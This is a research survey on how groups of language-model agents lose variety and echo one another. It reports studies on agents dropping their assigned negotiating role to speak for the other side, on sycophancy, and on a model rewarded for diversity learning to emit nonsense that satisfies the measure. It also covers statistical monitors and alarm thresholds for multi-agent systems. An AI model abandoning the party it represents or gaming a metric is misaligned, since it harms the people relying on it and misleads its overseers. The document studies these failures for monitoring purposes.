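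*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. It recommends mixing real data into every round. It also recommends avoiding very conservative settings when generating text, which is consistent with the effect of temperature in the equation. When several models train one another, it suggests freezing one that was trained on human data.

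The choice of data matters as well as the amount. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) pooled 32,768 original photographs, 10,000 fresh ones and 10,000 synthetic images, so about 81% of the pool was real. A model trained on 40,000 images picked for variety did far better than one trained on 40,000 picked at random from the same pool.

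## Models that converse or generate ideas without outside input

Training a model on its own output changes the model, but a conversation can narrow without any training because everything the model has written so far becomes part of the input for its next response.

When three copies of a model discuss what a town should do with an empty warehouse, one might suggest a climbing gym, another might add a café for the climbers, and the third might work out an entry fee. By the tenth message, nearly all of the text may be about climbing, so the models are most likely to keep writing about it. The gym then looks like a settled choice, although none of them has compared it with alternatives such as a library.

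How far a conversation converges on one topic depends on how strongly each reply follows the earlier ones. Suppose a conversation starts with one message on each of two topics, and each new message picks a topic with a probability equal to its share of the messages so far. The split eventually settles at a random value, with every value equally likely, so one conversation in five ends up with more than 90% of its messages on one topic. If the more common topic attracts more than its share of new messages (for example, 69% when it has 60% of the messages so far), it eventually takes over completely.

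### A thousand rounds without a topic

In the preprint *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk without a task. In the prompt, the researchers told the copies that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do anything they liked. Each copy saw recent messages and could retrieve older ones from a memory that held only the conversation. The researchers ran three 1,000-round conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

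The study tracked wording by counting the different words used so far, and meaning by running each block of ten rounds through an encoder. The distance between two blocks is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their encodings. Two other language models rated 200 pairs of blocks for similarity of meaning without seeing the distances, and their ratings fell as the distance rose (correlations of −0.86 and −0.72).

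The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped changing. Blocks from the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 away from the opening block. This shows that the conversation stayed near its starting point, but not that it narrowed. The evidence for narrowing comes from the diversity score in the table, which compares the first and last thirds of each conversation, and from the topic measures, which compare the first and last 100 rounds.

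| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score, as a share of its maximum | 0.716 | 0.696 |
| Effective number of topics in a block | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Weight of the main topic | 71% | 84% |

"Collapse" is a strong word for a 3% fall in the diversity score, though the fall in topics is substantial.

The researchers also gave six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to groups of three copies and compared the results with the human threads. Over the same amount of text, the human threads moved further from their opening (0.507 against 0.367) and had a much higher diversity score (0.562 against 0.249). These distances can't be compared with the 0.192 because they come from much shorter blocks of text. Adjusting for the larger number of people in a thread reduced the gap in diversity scores from 0.313 to 0.225. But people on AskReddit often answer the question separately, each from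 their own life, which steadily brings in outside material. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three people talking only to each other for 1,000 rounds would do better than the copies.

A single copy that read only its own earlier messages also changed early on and then changed little, so this pattern doesn't require copies to agree with or flatter one another. The models did not all end up writing alike, since a program trained to recognise them from their text still identified the two newest almost perfectly in the long conversations.

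### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. They varied the length of replies, the memory, the prompts, the number of copies and the software that ran the conversation. They also mixed different models and used versions with weaker safety training. None of these changes reliably widened the range of meaning. Some of the other attempts had stranger results:

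- Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but much of the text became incoherent. The average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02.
- A decoding method that penalised similarity to recent messages also increased the vocabulary but lowered the distance, from 0.144 to 0.110.
- Adjusting a model's internal values cut a measure of sycophancy by 58% without widening the conversation. The adjusted model would not simply agree that 2 + 2 = 4.
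- Rewarding a model for moving away from earlier meanings taught it to write nonsense, with a different kind of nonsense in each run.

The nonsense scored as more diverse, with statistically significant increases in both the distance between runs and the distance from the opening block. The preprint's claim that no change reliably increased the distance within a conversation holds only if that distance is measured from the second block, which leaves out the initial jump into nonsense. A model can evidently learn to satisfy a diversity measure as easily as it can learn to satisfy a judge model.

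Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that each attempt was just one way of carrying out an idea.

Only one condition introduced new material during the conversation. Every 30 rounds, the researchers added passages of unrelated text to the prompts of GPT-4-mini agents but did not store the passages in memory. The conversation shifted briefly, then returned to its narrow range. Relevant evidence might have had a lasting effect, but none of the conditions supplied any, such as search results, measurements or a person's reply. The study therefore supports a claim about closed conversations but provides little information about how much outside evidence would widen their range.

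### How earlier text pulls in later text

The proposed mechanism involves induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to appear again. If "gym" has followed "the climbing" five times, an induction head raises the probability of "gym" when "the climbing" appears a sixth time.

Kong and colleagues replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B and found 759 cases of this kind. The repeated text was the model's top prediction in 61% of them. The retrieval also grew slightly stronger as conversations went on (p = 0.04). This is a correlation in one small, older model, and the researchers call the feedback a candidate mechanism. They also found that rare words from the opening tended to disappear while common ones remained. This is weaker support for the mechanism, because rare words return less often in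 any text.

If developers train new models on such conversations, some of the variety will already be missing before model collapse begins.

### When an agent takes its partner's role

Agents with a task can lose track of their assigned roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. One agent represented the customer and the other the seller, each with private goals and tools. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and put together a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

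The researchers use the term "echoing" for when an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, including some between a doctor and a patient. They used GPT-4o to check the completed conversations for role changes, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 91% of a sample of 150. Echoing rates in the three commercial settings depended heavily on which model played the customer.

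| Customer's model | Echoing rate by setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |

Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and more reasoning effort did not lower the rate further. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing. In the medical conversations, most models never echoed, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed 30% of the time.

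Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which fits the idea that the partner's messages gradually outweigh the original instructions. But echoing may also start then because the parties are settling the terms. Most negotiations ended within ten turns, so settlement came around turn seven or eight, and an agent that summarises a deal can easily start using the seller's language. Longer negotiations with settlement delayed until the end would distinguish between these explanations.

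The most effective remedy was a required format in which each agent filled in a field with its role before writing its message, so that it restated whose side it was on just before it wrote. Echoing fell to about 9%. The researchers tested the format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, and the highest rates came from Gemini, so this was not a fall from 70%. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the remaining 9%.

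About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed task, so an operator who counted finished bookings would see nothing wrong. But when the customer's agent starts speaking for the hotel, her side of the negotiation disappears, including her budget and preferences, which are outside evidence for the hotel.

### Groups that brainstorm

Developers also use groups of agents to come up with ideas, hoping that discussion will produce more variety than one model could. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI. They ran 50 separate discussions for each arrangement of agents on each topic, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and each discussion produced one proposal. They compared the diversity of proposals across arrangements using the Vendi score, which matched the judgment of five doctoral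 students in 87% of comparisons.

Variety can fall across discussions even while a single discussion looks lively. Within a session, the ideas spread out somewhat from round to round as the group settled on a general direction. But when the researchers compared the final proposals, they found that separate groups had settled on similar directions, a loss of variety that a single transcript would not show.

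When models working alone wrote the proposals, those with more alignment training (training to follow human preferences) produced a narrower range of ideas of about the same quality. The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

**Hierarchy.** Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers had the highest score (8.08), and groups playing experts from different fields had the lowest (4.65). However, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote most of the proposals, rated the expert groups' proposals higher for quality than the early-career groups' (8.50 out of 10 against 7.88).

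Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority, but their other results make this doubtful. Groups with a senior leader produced proposals about as tightly clustered as those from groups with no roles or hierarchy. Groups that mixed senior and junior researchers in a hierarchy stayed varied. In a control with no hierarchy, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing junior ones. The combination of role and structure seems to matter, so a developer could not rely on a rule such as "leave out the experts".

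**Group size.** The researchers report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. Multiplying these figures by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so more than doubling the group increased variety only slightly. Each discussion produced one proposal regardless of group size, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

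**Communication.** Having agents write down ideas before seeing anyone else's produced the most initial variety, while splitting them into small, randomly changing subgroups preserved more criticism later on. Both arrangements delay the moment when everyone reads the same text. With o1-mini, however, using subgroups was associated with less variety, although the roles also differed in that comparison. GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range under every role and communication pattern tested. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that the main cause is the structure of the interaction rather than the model.

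### People who write with AI

People who all consult similar models can become less varied as a group even if they never talk to one another. Studies usually find that AI improves individual work but makes the whole collection more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported this in 2024 in a study that Kong and colleagues cite. In the preprint *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues describe the same pattern among people who use AI to come up with ideas. They argue that researchers who disagree about AI and creativity are often discussing different things, because the novelty of a single work can rise while the diversity of the collection falls.

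*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, in which case people could not restore variety by choosing different chatbots. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the earlier paper's central results. Their reanalysis contradicts its best-known example, that models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters. They also object to its baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, because two bread recipes resemble each other more than a recipe resembles a poem, whoever wrote them. Some excess similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, so retraining is not the only remedy. They leave open whether the effect is real.

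Experiments with mixed groups suggest that the loss of diversity depends on which tasks people do and which AI does. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports on 427 stories written in stages by people, AI or both, with 333 human participants. Human raters found stories produced entirely by AI more creative than those by people alone, but the AI stories were less diverse. The experimenters then gave one person a single job in an otherwise all-AI chain: planning, writing, reviewing or revising. Planning worked best, producing stories that were as creative as the all-AI ones, with extra variety that survived the later AI stages. Human planning may help because it happens before there is any AI text to follow.

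*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) goes against the usual finding. It compared networks of people, of AI agents and of both as they produced stories over several rounds. The AI networks had the highest average diversity (0.880) and the human ones the lowest (0.823). Mixed networks started at about the human level but gained the most diversity and ended as the most diverse. Some of the differences in average diversity are small compared with their uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the mixed networks runs from 0.806 to 0.913. The two experiments had opposite results on whether AI alone is more varied than people alone, so neither ranking is safe to generalise. In both, mixing people and AI could leave a group with more variety than it would otherwise have had.

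### When convergence matters

Less variety in agents' output is not a problem when a task has one good answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of physics problems, where forcing agents to differ may only produce errors.

The loss of variety matters when people need several options because they don't yet know which will work. Suppose a laboratory can try ten proposals, and each approach has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. With ten different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If the ten proposals contain only three distinct approaches, it is 49%. Even if discussion improved each of the three to a 30% chance, that chance would rise only to 66%, still well below the 89% from ten weaker approaches.

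Help from AI may clearly improve one person's story, but it creates a problem for an editor who receives a thousand stories with similar plots. A writer cannot see the similarity by looking only at her own work, and she has little reason to avoid it.

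## Measures, alarm levels and corrections

Suppose a foundation uses five AI agents to score grant proposals from 0 to 10. The agents score each proposal over 20 rounds. In every round, each agent rereads the documents, sees the other four agents' latest scores and gives a new score. The scores draw closer together, and the foundation wants to know whether the agents are correcting one another's mistakes or repeating them.

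### Mapping the loop and keeping some runs blind

She starts by listing every output that comes back as an input.

| Output | How it returns | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's score | The other four agents see it | one round |
| Each agent's written reasons | The agents read them in a shared memory | one round or more |
| The average score | The software lists high-scoring proposals first | a day |
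| Final scores | The developer puts them in next year's prompts as examples | a year |

Hiding the scores would close only one of these routes, and the map does not show how strong each route is. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a warning measure based only on the wiring, with each agent's links scaled to add up to 1 and a fixed discount of 0.9 per step. For any group in which every agent both sends and receives messages, the measure equals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whether the agents copy one another or barely respond. It can distinguish groups with loops from groups without them, but the gain still has to be measured separately.

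For a random tenth of the proposals, the operator also runs five blind copies of the agents, with the same models, prompts and documents but no access to the scores, the shared memory or the order of the list. The blind copies also give a new score in every round, because models often change an answer when they are simply asked again, as GPT-4o did in the experiments by Hao and colleagues. The difference between the blind and ordinary runs measures how much the agents influence one another. It does not measure accuracy, since the blind copies can all make the same mistake.

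### Estimating the gain

To estimate the loop gain, the operator runs a proposal twice from the same starting point. In one run, she raises the score that the other agents see for agent A by 0.10. Suppose each of those four agents then scores the proposal 0.015 higher, on average, than in the unaltered run. Together they have moved by 0.06, so 60% of the change has come back and the gain is 0.6. If she keeps the extra 0.10 in place, the combined change in the five visible scores grows to 0.16, then 0.196, and eventually

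$$\frac{0.10}{1-0.6}=0.25.$$

By then, Agent A's own score has risen by only about 0.02, so an operator who checked only the score she had altered would miss most of the loop's effect.

Adding up one round of changes gives the exact gain only if all the agents influence one another equally. If they don't, the person measuring it can make a single change, leave the system alone, and add up the changes in each round until each total is a steady fraction of the one before. That fraction is the spectral radius, which Qiu and colleagues used for one adviser and many users.

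Agents' scores also vary by chance, so measuring the effect of a small change takes many runs. If the combined score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the gain to within about ±0.2 would take 5,000 pairs of runs with a change of 0.10, but only 50 pairs with a change of a full point. However, agents may respond differently to the larger change if they find the resulting gap implausible. Trying several sizes in both directions would show whether the response is roughly proportional to the change.

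With 50 pairs and a full-point change, an estimated gain of 0.6 has a 95% range of about 0.4 to 0.8. With eight pairs, the range is roughly 0.1 to 1.1, so the loop could have almost no effect or could grow until the scores reach the top of the scale. It would be a mistake to pass the system because 0.6 is below 1 or because the test found no evidence of a gain above 1. The operator needs more runs, or a weaker loop, before she can rule out such growth.

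Even a range that lies wholly below 1 may not be good enough. A gain of 0.8 multiplies a lasting error by five. If the foundation can tolerate a multiplier of at most $M$, the upper end of the range has to be below

$$1-\frac{1}{M},$$

which is 0.5 if errors may no more than double. The five agents would fail that test. The operator could hide some of the scores, so that each agent sees two others instead of four. If the agents' response to each visible score stayed the same, the gain would fall to 0.3.

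She should also run the test while the agents disagree. In the majority-following groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, the gain was high in a divided group and low in a nearly unanimous one, so a test run after the agents agree would make the system look safer than it is.

The closest published measurement is in the preprint *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), which varies what one language-model agent receives from a neighbour and measures how far the agent's stated opinion moves. This "coupling gain" differed between models and stayed stable when the wording changed. A control suggested that it reflects how a model responds to evidence in general rather than to peers in particular. The coupling gain describes one agent's response, but the gain of a whole loop also depends on how many agents respond and to whom.

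Published values also need care because the threshold of 1 does not fit every way of calculating the radius. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies that threshold to errors that spread between agents. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which deals with AI evaluators that pick up one another's preferences, sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so its radius can never be below 1. An operator who compared its figures with the usual threshold would conclude that every group was unstable. According to the preprint, the size of the excess over 1 matters. The five grant agents, with a gain of 0.6, would have a radius of 1.6 under that convention.

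### The cumulative-sum alarm

A gain test shows how the system responds to a deliberate change on one day. To watch the system between tests, the operator needs a measure that she can compute in every round and an alarm level for it. She might use the agreement among the five scores, measured by how close together they are. The blind runs give her the average agreement without influence and its standard deviation. She then expresses each live round as an excess $x_t$, the number of standard deviations by which agreement exceeds the blind average. (The same method would work with the divergence from baseline in the song experiment, a diversity score or the mutual-support rate of two raters.)

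An alarm that looks at one round at a time is poor at catching a small, lasting shift. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),\qquad S_0=0.$$

The allowance $k$ is the excess the operator chooses to ignore in each round. The sum $S_t$ never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$.

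With an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 4 and a steady excess of 1, the sum rises by 0.5 a round and reaches the limit in round eight. An excess of 2 would trigger the alarm in round three. An excess of 0.6 would take 40 rounds, twice as long as a proposal stays open, and an excess of 0.4 would never trigger it. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the operator most wants to catch, which is the source of the common default of 0.5.

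Engineers usually describe the trade-off between false alarms and delay by the average number of rounds before an alarm. According to the manual for SAS's statistical software, this number should be high when nothing is wrong and low after a shift. The table assumes independent, normally distributed fluctuations and an allowance of 0.5. Its last row shows a simple alarm that goes off whenever a single round is at least three standard deviations above the baseline.

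| Alarm | Rounds between false alarms | Rounds to detect an excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit 3 | about 120 | 6.4 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | about 340 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | about 930 | 10.4 |
| Single round above 3 | about 740 | 44 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 delays detection by two rounds and removes nearly two thirds of the false alarms. The single-round alarm takes four times as long to detect a change as the CUSUM with a limit of 5, and still gives more false alarms. A foundation with 1,000 proposals a year would run 20,000 rounds, so even one false alarm in 340 rounds could mean several dozen investigations a year.

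*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the method to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, and cites the classical result that a limit of $\ln\gamma$ gives an average of at least $\gamma$ rounds between false alarms. This holds when the detector adds up log-likelihood ratios, as it does here for a shift of exactly one standard deviation. The bound is conservative, since a limit of 4 guarantees an average of only 55 rounds, compared with the 340 in the table.

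*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared methods for detecting the start of a made-up passage in a single model's output. At the same false alarm rate, a learned CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start, while a simpler token-by-token detector took 31. These delays count only the passages the detectors caught, so a detector could look fast by missing the difficult ones.

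### Setting the limit from blind runs

The table's assumptions will not hold exactly for the grant agents, because their scores in one round depend on those in the last. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which argues for this kind of monitoring, suggests looking for changes in how each output depends on earlier ones. More simply, the operator can run the detector on 200 blind runs, record the highest sum in each, and set the limit at the value that only ten of them exceeded. About 5% of runs without influence would then set off the alarm. Because she has only 200 runs, the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 8.5%.

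Under this limit, any influence counts as abnormal, although the foundation presumably lets the agents see each other's scores because it expects some useful influence. If a moderate rise in agreement is acceptable, she can raise the allowance to cover it. Otherwise the alarm will eventually go off even if the loop has settled at a higher level of agreement, because a CUSUM detects a lasting excess whether or not it is still growing.

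Updating the limit from live data would be risky, though convenient. The detector in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) adjusts its limit to keep the long-run rate of false alarms at a level the designer chose. If the agents slowly formed an echo chamber, the limit could adjust to the new level of agreement and the alarms would stop. Blind runs still provide a baseline that the live agents have not influenced.

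### Checking accuracy as well

An agreement alarm can go off both when agents echo one another and when they agree for a good reason. If one agent notices that a proposal's budget counts the same salary twice, for example, the others should lower their scores too. To tell the two cases apart, the operator mixes in test proposals, such as old applications whose outcome she knows or new ones with a planted error. If accuracy on these rises along with agreement, she can leave the agents alone. If accuracy falls, the agents are misleading one another. If it stays the same, the loop has done no visible harm yet, but five matching scores are now weaker evidence than they were before.

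Accuracy takes longer to measure than agreement. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with conventional error rates requires about 290 test proposals in each of the blind and ordinary groups. The agreement alarm can react within one proposal, so it is more useful for prompting an investigation than for deciding whether accuracy has fallen.

### Do alarm levels carry over from one system to another?

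No alarm level for echo chambers among AI agents appears to have been validated in deployment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, lists conformity among six main ways groups of agents fail. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing agents with suitable baselines and testing in stages, but they wrote in July 2025 that the field had no established standards, and none of the proposals above amounts to one.

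The closest evidence concerns agents that get stuck in loops, drift from their goal or work from corrupted data, rather than echo chambers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes CUSUM alarms for these failures. Dubey set the limits using only healthy runs and tested the alarms on 2,823 runs, where most of the failures were planted. When the main monitor was calibrated on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, it did no better than chance and gave false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

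A monitor can also rank runs well and still have a useless alarm level. On runs from another project, Dubey's monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones about 75% of the time, but at an alarm level meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught fewer than 5% of the failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, so the sum had little time to build up. Operators should therefore expect an alarm level copied from a paper to fail, and should repeat the blind runs after every change of model.

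In the same study, a check against outside evidence worked better than the statistical alarm. A short program recomputed each run's stated total from the data the agent had actually received. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical alarm caught 54% with false alarms in 17%. Dubey then sent each flagged run back to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent try again. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when he simply reran them. The check works only where a program can recompute the answer, so it can verify a grant budget but not a proposal's originality.

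### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose the operator adds a checking agent that looks things up and tells the five agents how far to move their scores. The scores change while the checker is looking things up. If a proposal deserves a 5 and the agents give it a 7, the checker may still be telling them to lower their scores after they have already done so.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a preprint, works out when this makes matters worse. In the simplest case, nothing except the checker pulls the agents towards the truth, and the error $e$ changes by

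$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\beta\,e_{t-\delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the correction and $\delta$ is its delay in rounds. The table follows an initial error of 2 points with a delay of two rounds.

| Strength | Start | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

The weaker correction overshoots slightly and then settles. The stronger one would remove most of the error at once if it arrived on time, but it arrives late. As a result, it keeps pushing the scores down after they pass the right value, then pushes them up for too long, and each swing is larger than the last.

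The error dies out only if the strength is below

$$\beta_{\max}=2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}.$$

| Delay in rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stable strength | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.285 |

These are self-amplification thresholds for a loop that runs through the checker, but here the growing error alternates in direction instead of building up on one side. The ceiling can be higher if some agents always hold the true value and the others respond to them without delay. With corrections delayed by two rounds, it rises from 0.618 to 0.78 when the pull from these agents removes half of the slowest-fading error each round. If messages between agents arrive as late as the corrections do, the two effects add up, and a single ceiling applies to their sum. An operator can avoid the problem by freezing a proposal's scores until the check comes back, which reduces the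 effective delay to zero but slows the decision.

The evidence that language-model agents behave like this is weaker than it first appeared. The June 2026 version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), claimed that experiments on five open models had confirmed the predicted swings. In a September revision, Itkin corrected an error in how the delays were labelled and scaled back the claim. In the experiments, three agents estimated quantities with known values, and a program outside the models computed a delayed correction with a strength of 0.5. The prompt told the agents to follow the correction and one another and to ignore what they knew.

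Across eight questions, the estimates in all six models tested varied more when the correction was delayed by five rounds than when it was immediate, and the difference was statistically significant in five models. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was 4.8 times as large with the delay. In the five models with a significant difference, 96% to 100% of the delayed runs swung clearly to both sides of the true value, compared with 0% to 4% of the runs without delay. These results show that agents will pass on a late correction when told to, but not that an ordinary checking agent, whose advice they are free to doubt, would produce the same swings.

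The June version also claimed that factual questions were immune. The argument was that an answer can be wrong or right but cannot overshoot the truth, so once the error reaches zero it should stay there. Itkin has withdrawn this as a general claim, because it holds only if nothing keeps reintroducing the error. Suppose a faulty agent adds 1 unit of error in every round, while the checker removes as much error as there was one round earlier, up to 2 units. Starting from zero, the error runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats, without going below zero.

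It is not yet known whether late correction destabilises factual answers in practice. A new experiment with 400 factual questions did not settle this because the agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on what one assumes about the missing answers, a delay of five rounds could have made the errors more or less variable.

### Where to put the checkers

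In a large network, the operator also has to choose which agents to check. Itkin's method places checkers one at a time, each on the agent where it would most reduce a measure of how far disturbances spread, and recalculates after each placement. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

On a test network of three groups of five agents joined by single links, eight checkers placed by Itkin's method lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it to 2.5 on average. Checking the best-connected agents lowered it only to 2.9, probably because this puts several checkers in the same neighbourhood. The gain over random placement was small, though, and Itkin has not tried the method with language models. He also gives an example in which the placement with the better score leaves a larger average squared error. For the five grant agents, who all see one another,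 placement makes no difference because every position is the same.

### Resisting errors and accepting corrections

Instead of adding a checker, the operator could tell the agents to stand by their own judgement. Hao and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both found that such prompts block good advice along with bad. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this trade-off in 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, also a preprint. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer. The peers' answer was wrong if the model had been right, and right if the model had been wrong. Resistance is the share of right answers a model kept, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrected.

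Without any remedy, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers on a broad multiple-choice test and corrected 59.6% of their wrong ones. On short factual questions, which a model can answer only from memory, they kept 17.8% and corrected 94.3%. The researchers then tried five prompts that asked for an immediate answer and a sixth that asked the model to reason first. On each test, the average results for the five immediate-answer prompts fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. One of these five, which told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name, was the researchers' own attempt to avoid this trade-off.

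The table gives changes in percentage points on the multiple-choice test. The last column is a break-even ratio that I calculated. The prompt improves accuracy only if the cases where an agent is right and its peers are unanimously wrong outnumber the cases where the agent is wrong and its peers are unanimously right by more than this factor.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Break-even ratio |
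|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 1.1 |
| Name a reason to change | +4.9 | −10.7 | 2.2 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 1.9 |

Competent, independent peers are far from these ratios. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, an agent will be wrong against four right peers 64 times as often as it is right against four wrong ones. Telling it to resist would then do more harm than good. Resisting can help overall when the peers share a bias or an attacker controls them. Before she changes the prompt, the operator can check the ratio by counting both kinds of disagreement in the blind runs on test proposals, where the agents have not yet influenced one another.

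When one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the correct answer, the rate at which models adopted the group's answer fell from 22.8% to 15.3%. A prompt that added a second wrong answer to break the unanimity had no clear effect. This is a reason not to appoint an agent just to disagree.

Asking the models to reason before answering was the only remedy that improved both measures, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often work out the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on memory, neither changed detectably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing a similar pattern across their tests, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On a set of very hard science questions, where the models' reasoning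 often failed, reasoning first improved one measure but worsened the other, as the other prompts had.

They suggest that looking up a source or running a program would help on questions where reasoning does not, though they have not tested this. The grant agents could add up a budget or look up a cited study before they see anyone else's score. The agents have no such check for whether an idea is worth funding, so on that question a prompt can only make them more stubborn or more easily led.
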